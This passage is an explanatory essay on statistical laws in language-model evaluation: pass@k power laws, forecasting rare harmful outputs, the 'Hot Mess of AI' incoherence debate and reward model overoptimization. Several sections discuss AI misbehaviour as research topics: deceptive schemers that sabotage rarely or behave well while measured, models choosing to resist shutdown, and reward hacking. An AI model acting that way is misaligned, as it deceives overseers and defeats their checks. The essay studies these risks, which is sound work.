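The coefficients a and b depend on the language model and the set of problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted the law to results from seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The last three columns below show the formula's results with their coefficients for three of those models.

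| Model size | a | b | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 4% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.4% | 28% | 74% |
| 12 billion | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 47% | 87% |

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the law is less exact than the laws for training loss. The law fit worst on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems that require formal proofs.

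All the points on a plot of success against k come from one set of counts. Researchers make N attempts at each problem and count the C correct ones. They then estimate the chance that k attempts would all fail as the share of all possible selections of k attempts from the N that contain no correct one. A curve for 128 problems is therefore based on 128 counts, however many points it has. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this breaks an ordinary straight-line fit's assumptions that the points are independent and equally noisy.

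Success is also guaranteed to rise smoothly with more attempts, because an extra attempt can't undo an earlier success. The data could only have contradicted the specific rate at which success rises.

### One problem and many

The rate is surprising because it does not hold for any single problem. If a language model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that k attempts all fail is

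(1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about one time in a thousand. When failure is rare, −ln(success) is almost equal to the failure rate, because −ln(1 − x) is close to x for small x. So for one problem, −ln(success), the left side of the law, should fall exponentially, with each further attempt multiplying it by a constant factor. Under a power law, each doubling of the attempts multiplies it by a constant factor, which is 0.77 with the exponent of the largest Pythia model.

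Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each problem separately and report that every one falls exponentially, as the formula requires. This check could hardly have failed, because the estimate described above depends only on N and C. When k is much smaller than N, the estimate is very close to (1 − C/N)^k, regardless of the order of the successes. But nobody had reason to doubt the formula, because each attempt starts over from the same prompt.

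The power law appears when problems of different difficulty are averaged. The simplest case is a large set of problems whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is a power law with an exponent of 1 once k is large. The table compares this set with one in which every problem has p = 0.5, and with another in which most problems are either very hard or very easy. In all three, a single attempt succeeds half the time.

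| Attempts k | Every problem has p = 0.5 | p spread evenly | p piled up near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 8×10⁻²⁹ % | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻²⁹⁹ % | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Failure rate for large k | 0.5^k | 1/k | 1/√(πk) |

Easy problems are usually solved early, so the average failure rate soon depends mostly on the hard ones. After 100 attempts, a problem with p = 0.1 remains unsolved about once in 38,000 times, while one with p = 0.001 remains unsolved 90% of the time. The threshold is around p = 1/k, so the failure rate after k attempts is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. When p is spread evenly, that share is 1/k. When hard problems are more common, the share and the failure rate fall more slowly as k grows.

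The exact version takes one more step. Suppose that near zero the density of problems is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the average failure rate for large k is

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Each problem contributes an exponential, and their sum is a power law. The exponent b comes entirely from the shape of the pile near zero. An even spread has b = 1, and the last column of the table has b = 1/2. Not every spread works. If no problem has p below 0.01, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts can be at most 0.004%, and from there it falls at least exponentially.

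### What the two theorems add

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is a power law with exponent b − 1, then −ln(success) falls as a power law with exponent −b for large k. They also proved the converse, provided that the density is continuous near zero and no group of problems has p exactly equal to zero.

The theorems therefore replace the question of why success follows a power law in k with the question of why difficulty follows a power law near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures but tested neither. The first is that people who build benchmarks deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. The second is that researchers are more likely to publish and discuss a pattern when it is as neat as a power law.

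Still, the second regularity is easier to work with. It implies that b depends on the set of problems as well as the language model. Adding a thousand trivial problems to a benchmark would lower a and leave b unchanged for large k. Removing the hardest problems would end the power law. Anyone with the data could test these predictions.

The theorems also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception in data on attempts to bypass safety training. Its curve fell faster than any power law because the model had no cluster of near-zero success rates that could have slowed the fall. The explanation is convincing, but it was not a prediction, because the curve and the spread of difficulty both summarise the same counts.

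Both theorems describe the limit of very many attempts, when almost every problem has been solved, but the fitted curves often cover a different range. According to the coefficients above, the smallest Pythia model still fails 74% of the time after 10,000 attempts, so −ln(success) is 1.34, which is not close to the failure rate of 0.74. Some feature of the whole distribution of difficulty must make the model's curve look straight over that range, but that feature can't be identified from the theorems, because they apply only in the limit.

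No real benchmark can follow the power law forever either. In a set of 128 problems, one is the hardest. If its p is above zero, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, and if its p is zero, the average must level off. Brown and colleagues found the second case in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3 70B solved every problem they had sampled except one, on which 10,000 attempts never produced the official answer, which was wrong. One impossible problem in 128 keeps the failure rate at or above 0.8% however many attempts the model makes, while the power law predicts that it will keep falling towards zero.

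### Forecasting from few attempts

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a researcher can estimate the spread and calculate the rest of the curve from it. Researchers usually compute success for the values of k that the data allow and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems. Problems with p = 0.001 and p = 0.0001 will both usually have no successes in 100 attempts, so the data cannot distinguish them. But researchers know how many problems had no successes, and they can choose a distribution that predicts that number.

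On artificial data with a known exponent, this distributional estimator had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit, or equivalently needed between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. The team did not run this comparison on real data, where the true exponent is unknown. When they applied both methods to all the real results, the exponents were similar on the mathematics problems. Both methods used the same counts, so this agreement suggests the arithmetic is right but is not a held-out test.

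Kazdan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran a held-out test the following autumn. They took existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems, gave each method a small part of them, and compared its forecasts with the success rates in the full records. In one comparison, each method received 10,000 attempts in total, an average of fewer than 100 per problem, and forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts per problem.

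The distributional estimator did less well than the artificial data had suggested. It consistently underestimated success after many attempts because its binning of success rates exaggerated the number of very hard problems. The straight-line method did worse, and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. That result counts less against Brown's law than it seems to, because the regression, as Kazdan and colleagues define it, makes success itself a power of k, which grows without limit, whereas a·k^(−b) never goes below zero and so never implies a success rate above 100%.

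Their own method drops the bins. It assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1)

and finds the α and β that make the observed counts of successes and failures most probable. The result is called a beta-binomial model. The even spread in the table above has α = β = 1, and the spread with piles at both ends has α = β = 1/2. For large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−α). The method also directs more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, because easy problems carry little information about what happens at large k.

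The new method's forecasts were the closest to the real success rates across the models and problem sets that Kazdan and colleagues tried. They could not separate the effect of the new distribution from the effect of choosing which problems to retry on real data, but they could in a simulation. They used only four attempts at each of 64 problems of evenly spread difficulty to forecast success after 1,000 attempts. The typical error was about 17 percentage points for the older estimator and 0.4 for the beta-binomial model. The simulation favours the new method, because an even spread is itself a beta distribution, which is what the beta-binomial model assumes.

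Whatever the method, a few attempts per problem can't show whether the unsolved problems are impossible or just very hard. Suppose that a fifth of the problems have no successes after 50 attempts, and that the rest are easy. If the unsolved problems are impossible, success will stay at 80%. If each has a 0.001 probability of being solved per attempt, each had a 95% chance of going unsolved in 50 attempts, but the model will solve practically all of them within 10,000. The data barely distinguish these two cases, so the forecast depends on the assumed distribution. A beta distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so it always predicts that success will approach 100%.

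The model also assumes that each problem's p stays fixed across attempts, so it doesn't cover the common practice of showing a language model its failed program and the error message before it tries again.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, a paper from November 2026, uses the beta-binomial approach in a new setting. It starts from a predicted success rate for each question and forecasts success after five and ten attempts. Treating p as a distribution accounts for differences in difficulty between questions with the same predicted rate. Putting the predicted rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k ignores these differences. For example, if a prediction of 0.5 covers equal numbers of questions with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 97% success after five attempts, while the true figure is 70%.

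### Rare failures among many queries

Developers face a related problem when they test a language model for rare harmful behaviour before release. Most queries may have almost no chance of producing the behaviour, but a released model answers billions of queries, and the few most dangerous ones account for much of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous the worst query will be from a test with far fewer queries.

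They begin with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This is more informative than a single response, since a query with p = 0.01 will usually look harmless. They convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and has no upper limit. Their main assumption is that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

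ln(share above ψ) = c − s·ψ

They fit c and s to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst query among n should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

−ln p = e^(−c/s)·n^(−1/s)

This has the same form as Brown's law, but here n is the number of different queries and p is the probability for the worst of them. In an invented example, the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest probability will be 0.56% among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000.

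The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three types. The straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The theorem does not determine which type applies to language models, or how many queries it takes to get close to the limit. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel distribution with a loose analogy between drawing more queries and training for longer, so the evidence for it is how well it predicts.

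They tested it on queries that they had not used in the fit. Using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour for up to 500,000 queries, reusing queries from a pool of 100,000 to reach that number. One group of tests concerned the disclosure of harmful information. In another, a language model with one of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown.

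The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of the top ten. The average errors are on a logarithmic scale, so the table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: probability for the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
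| Harmful information: chance of at least one such response | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 | 12,500 |

A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the factor of 47. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

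The errors for the worst system prompt are small partly because some system prompts in the test set already made the misaligned answer likely, which left little to forecast. When no system prompt in the test set had raised that answer's probability above one half, the average error was 14 percentage points, against 18 for the baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate when Jones and colleagues averaged over sets of ten questions.

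The baseline is also easy to beat, since ordinary queries determine most of its shape. A developer would naturally guess that the worst query after release will be about as bad as the worst one in the test. Jones and colleagues compared that guess with the straight line in a smaller experiment, with forecasts for up to 10,000 queries. The guess was typically off by a factor of 3 and the straight line by a factor of 1.5, which is better evidence for the method than the enormous ratios in the table.

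The largest extrapolation in any of the worst-query tests was from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes. Even if the line stays straight, ten points determine its slope only to within about 30%. In the invented example, that uncertainty alone puts the highest probability among a billion queries anywhere from 13% to 48%. Checking such a forecast would take a test as large as the deployment. The method also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, but people trying to make a model misbehave will change their queries when the first ones fail.

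## Incoherence as a share of error

The probability p that a language model succeeds on one attempt determines how consistently it fails. A model with p at zero fails on every run, while one with p at one half often succeeds when rerun after a failure. This matters for AI safety because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different precautions from one that fails unpredictably.

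Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, measured how much of language models' error comes from inconsistency. The paper's mathematical identity is certain and its main measured correlation is well supported, but together they give little support to its forecast about future AI failures.

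### Bias and variance

Suppose a language model answers the same numerical question many times. Its average answer may be wrong, and its individual answers may vary around that average. The average squared error is exactly the sum of the two effects:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared gap between each answer and the average answer. If the correct answer is 10 and the language model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half, its average is 13. Its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its error is 13.

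In statistics, the variation usually comes from training a model again. Hägele and colleagues instead run a finished language model again, and define

error-incoherence = variance / error

This share is 4/13, or 0.31, in the example. It would be 0 if the language model gave the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers varied but averaged out to the correct one.

The decomposition is an identity, so no measurement can contradict it. The paper examines how the ratio changes between tasks and between language models, which the identity does not determine. It does not multiply the ratio by the error to "predict" the variance, which would be circular in the same way as the fitted ratio in capability density.

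### What a pass rate determines

One of the paper's benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Each repair is checked with unit tests, small programs that each test one behaviour of the software. A passed test counts as 1, a failed test as 0, and the target is always 1.

If a language model passes a test with probability p, its average result is p. The squared error is 1 on every failure and 0 on every pass, so the error is 1 − p. The bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which gives

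variance / error = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A language model that passes 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that never passes has 0.

With several tests, the SWE-bench formula averages the errors and the variances over the tests, so the ratio depends on more than the average score. The figures below are calculated from that formula, and Hägele and colleagues do not report them.

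| Pass rate, test A | Pass rate, test B | Average score | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

If m is the average pass rate and V is the variance of the pass rates between tests, the general result is

error-incoherence = m − V/(1 − m)

The ratio can therefore never exceed the average score. How far it falls below that score depends on whether the failures are concentrated in tests that the language model always fails or spread over tests that it sometimes passes.

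Error-incoherence is also the share of failures that a second attempt would remove, because bias² is the average of (1 − p)², which is the chance that two independent attempts both fail. In the three problem sets from the discussion of repeated attempts, one attempt failed half the time and two attempts both failed 25%, 33% and 38% of the time, so their error-incoherence is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 respectively. Anyone who knows the success rates after one and two attempts can calculate error-incoherence without further data.

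On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence depends on how a language model's wrong answers are distributed, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a model chooses the right option half the time. If it chooses the same wrong option whenever it errs, its error-incoherence under the squared-error version is 0.50. If it spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options, the figure is 0.67.

The paper's main graphs use a logarithmic version of the decomposition, and Hägele and colleagues report that the squared version behaves much the same way. The logarithmic ratio also depends only on p when a question has two options and the language model gives definite answers rather than probabilities. The ratio is p/(1 − p) when p is below one half, and almost exactly 1 when p is above one half.

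### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The team ran its experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. All of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Task | What the language model does | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions | 30 per question: 3 with each of 10 sets of worked examples |
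| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it would resist being disconnected | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software | 30 runs of each task |

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues found this on all their tasks and with every frontier model they measured.

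The finding that error-incoherence rises as accuracy falls has real content, because the data could have shown the opposite. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called it trivial, since everybody makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't by themselves raise error-incoherence. If a language model's pass rate falls from 90% to 50% on every test in a set, its error-incoherence also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5. For error-incoherence to rise while accuracy falls, the pattern of failures has to change. For example, a language model might get 90 of 100 quick questions right every time and the other 10 wrong in the same way every time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. If it gets each slow question right half the time, its error-incoherence on those questions is at least 0.5.

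Question difficulty could still explain the link, because language models tend to reason longer about harder questions. To control for this, the team split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. On GPQA, the longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

Even with this control, the correlation could reflect the questions more than the language models. A short argument may justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer runs would then spread over more options, whichever language model or person did the reasoning. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because spreading the wrong answers over three options can raise the ratio from 0.50 to 0.67.

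The objection applies less to SWE-bench, because a unit test has no wrong options to choose from. Longer runs scored roughly the same as shorter ones but had a much higher ratio. This could happen if long runs sometimes break what short runs get right and sometimes fix what short runs never fix, though a longer attempt may also make more repairs possible.

Other work on agents (language models that take a series of actions with software tools) has reached similar conclusions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same task diverge early and that the differences carry forward, so longer runs vary more. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) used repeated runs to study why agents from 11 model families sometimes fail tasks they can do. It attributes many of these failures to chance choices that gradually lead an agent away from the sequence of tools typical of successful runs.

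None of this shows that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave the language models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives the models more room to notice and correct mistakes. When a run gets long on its own, the model may already be having trouble.

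Averaging several answers also lowered the ratio. The team drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as it must when independent answers are averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Groups of ten would lower a ratio of 0.50 to 0.09. As the team notes, averaging is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

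### The mixed effect of model size

The hot mess theory concerns intelligence, so the most direct test would be whether larger language models have higher error-incoherence. The results vary with question difficulty and model family. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the questions with the shortest reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those with the longest. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not.

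The abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM called this selective. Gemma 3's ratio fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence, and only one is mixed.

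Of the three settings, only the mixed one measures errors of real language models. In one of the others, the team trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, which the team takes to mean that they learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But the transformers always chose the most probable next digit, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from random sampling of digits. RobertM adds that the smaller transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, which is not evidence that they had a different objective.

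The last setting is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank the entities that the first group considered smarter as less coherent. The second group judged how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which differs from variance divided by error. The survey also records only eleven people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about how language models fail.

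A rise in incoherence with model size would also need no special explanation, because when a language model's pass rate on one test improves from 50% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by definition. A fall on easy questions is more informative, since it suggests that the larger models' remaining errors come increasingly from questions they get wrong the same way every time. In its revised summary, the team describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence.

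### High incoherence in a reliable system

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it does not measure how large the variance and bias are. RobertM gives the example of a language model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 0.999, yet it hardly ever fails, and RobertM asks why the ratio should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position than the reverse. He argued that if the model did pursue a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would change from one run to the next.

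That reply assumes that a high ratio means the failures differ from one another, which isn't true for a pass/fail test. Suppose a language model does its job on 99% of runs and commits the same act of sabotage on the other 1%. Its error-incoherence is 0.99, although its failures are identical. The ratio measures whether a failure recurs when the model repeats the same task, not whether the failures serve a common purpose.

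This also limits Sohl-Dickstein's answer to the complaint that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, meaning AI systems that hide their real aims from their developers. He says they fall under bias, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome the developers don't want. This is true of a schemer that sabotages a task every time, but not of one that does so rarely. A schemer might also behave well while researchers are measuring it.

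David Johnston, defending the paper in the comments on RobertM's post, made a better argument. He argued that a capable system with a wrong goal has no reason to choose at random unless doing so serves the goal at least as well, so its failures should usually be consistent. Another commenter pointed out that random choice often does serve a goal, since the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves unpredictably.

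Much of the dispute concerns the word "incoherence". In ordinary use it suggests confused or self-defeating behaviour, but by the definition in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a broken language model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this consequence. The paper's conference abstract stated that language models become more incoherent the longer they reason. After the criticism, a member of the team wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term, and the later version refers to "error-incoherence" and to more incoherent failures.

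Other measures of consistency can move in the opposite direction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| Pass rate p | Error | Error-incoherence | Consistency, (2p − 1)² |
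|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Above a pass rate of one half, any improvement makes the agent both more consistent and more "incoherent". This may be why *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI*. Neither measure is wrong, because consistency describes all of an agent's results and incoherence describes only its errors.

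Graham and colleagues add that even real variation is not necessarily a sign of confusion. A question may be ambiguous, or the language model may have no preference between the answers. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed to value the lives of people from some countries above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The same problem could affect the Model-Written Evals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

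To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with a clear answer or high stakes, and asked every language model each one 20 times. Another language model then sorted the replies into groups that contradict each other. Replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models fell into an average of about 1.06 groups per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on narrow sets of bad examples contradicted themselves much more, and one trained to write insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways. Graham and colleagues don't conclude that frontier models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

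### From error shares to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI systems may fail through something like industrial accidents more often than by coherently pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and about badly chosen training goals.

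They offer two reasons to expect this beyond their data. One is that systems that reliably optimise a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so getting one should take considerable effort. RobertM replied in a post that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which language models do because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was the point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to achieve. But then the argument gives no reason to think that reliable pursuit of a goal will be harder to train than anything else.

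Their other reason, which recent evidence supports, is that small deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified the mistakes in failed runs of agents on long tasks. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their mistakes in only about one run in seven. In 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself. Failures like these resemble accidents and are common among current agents.

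The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* were poorly suited to showing whether failures from incoherence will outnumber failures from wrong goals. The team could measure bias only on tasks with well-defined targets, and it believes that these tasks involved no meaningful flaw in what the language models were trained to do. A benchmark score also can't distinguish a consistent error caused by ignorance from one caused by a wrong goal.

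The paper's own analysis shows how the forecast could reverse. It divides bias into failure to meet the training objective and the difference between that objective and what people intended. More capable systems should reduce the first part and the variance towards zero, but not the second part. Suppose variance contributes 0.20 to the error and a badly chosen objective contributes 0.02, so the error-incoherence is 0.91. If greater capability cuts the variance a hundredfold and the objective stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.09. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a badly specified objective would come to dominate the error, so their forecast covers only goals that nobody trained for.

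Johnston thinks the results are still some evidence against a common worry in AI safety, that systems will become capable in new situations faster than they learn the right goals for them. Such a system should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures count against the worry, though Johnston considers them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Sohl-Dickstein is more confident. He expects measured trends in the components of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because laws for training loss have often extrapolated well from small systems. But those laws use loss to predict loss, while the forecast about accidents uses a share of benchmark error to predict what kind of harm a far more capable system will cause, and nobody has tested that step.

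Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that outputs vary more on complex tasks but rejects the policy conclusions. Kinne is most concerned about a system whose answers stay consistent but gradually become less accurate, for instance after a series of updates. This drift would appear as bias in the decomposition if someone kept checking the answers against the truth, but organisations that use AI often have no current set of correct answers.

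The forecast also gives no date, type of system or share of failures, so almost any record of future incidents would fit it. To give it predictive content, its proponents would have to publish a rule for telling an accident from the pursuit of a wrong goal, and state in advance what share of serious incidents they expect to be accidents.

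## The law of reward model overoptimization

Reward hacking, which Hägele and colleagues think deserves more attention, also follows a law. Developers want language models to write responses that people like, but they can't afford to ask people about millions of responses. So they collect a smaller number of human comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network that can score any response. They then optimize the language model for a high score. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

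The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Raising the score it gives improves the responses up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proposed equations for this rise and fall in quality. One of them passed a test of predictions made in advance, but it is hard to estimate where quality will peak without optimizing past that point.

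### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. A gold score of 0 is the starting model's average, and the unit is one standard deviation.

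"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies two ways of optimizing the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights in many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy reward model gave "A sponge" the highest score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the team averaged over many prompts.

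### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimized model has moved from the starting model:

KL = Σ P_new(y) · ln(P_new(y)/P_start(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and the unit is the nat. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models are identical, and ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, if the optimized model always gives a single response that the starting model gave 1% of the time.

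For best-of-n sampling, researchers usually calculate it from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single random response has a density of 1 everywhere on this scale, while the best of n has a density of n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1)·ln u over best-of-n responses. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

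The derivation treats responses as a continuum, so the same response never turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a language model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and keeps growing with n. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With n = 1,000, the formula is nearly exact if no response has a probability above one in a billion. This condition usually holds for long responses but not for two-word answers to riddles.

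The correction matters little for forecasts about best-of-n sampling, because a law stated in terms of the formula can be restated in terms of n. It matters more for comparisons with reinforcement learning, which have another problem. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Some changes to a language model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. They therefore advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

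### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gold score. The fitted laws are

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own α and β. The peak is where the derivative with respect to d is zero, which gives α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n sampling and α − β ln d − β = 0 for reinforcement learning. The table shows the solutions and an example with invented coefficients.

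| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Example: peak | 1.25 at 6.25 nats | 1.79 at 20 nats |
| Example: gain gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In the best-of-n example, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples, which is too many for anyone to observe that part of the curve in practice.

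Both laws have testable consequences that hold for any positive coefficients. The gold score cannot level off, or recover after it has started to fall, so a measured curve that rose to a plateau would contradict both laws. At a quarter of the KL divergence where it peaks, the gold score must be 75% of its maximum under the best-of-n law and 85% under the reinforcement learning law.

### What the team predicted

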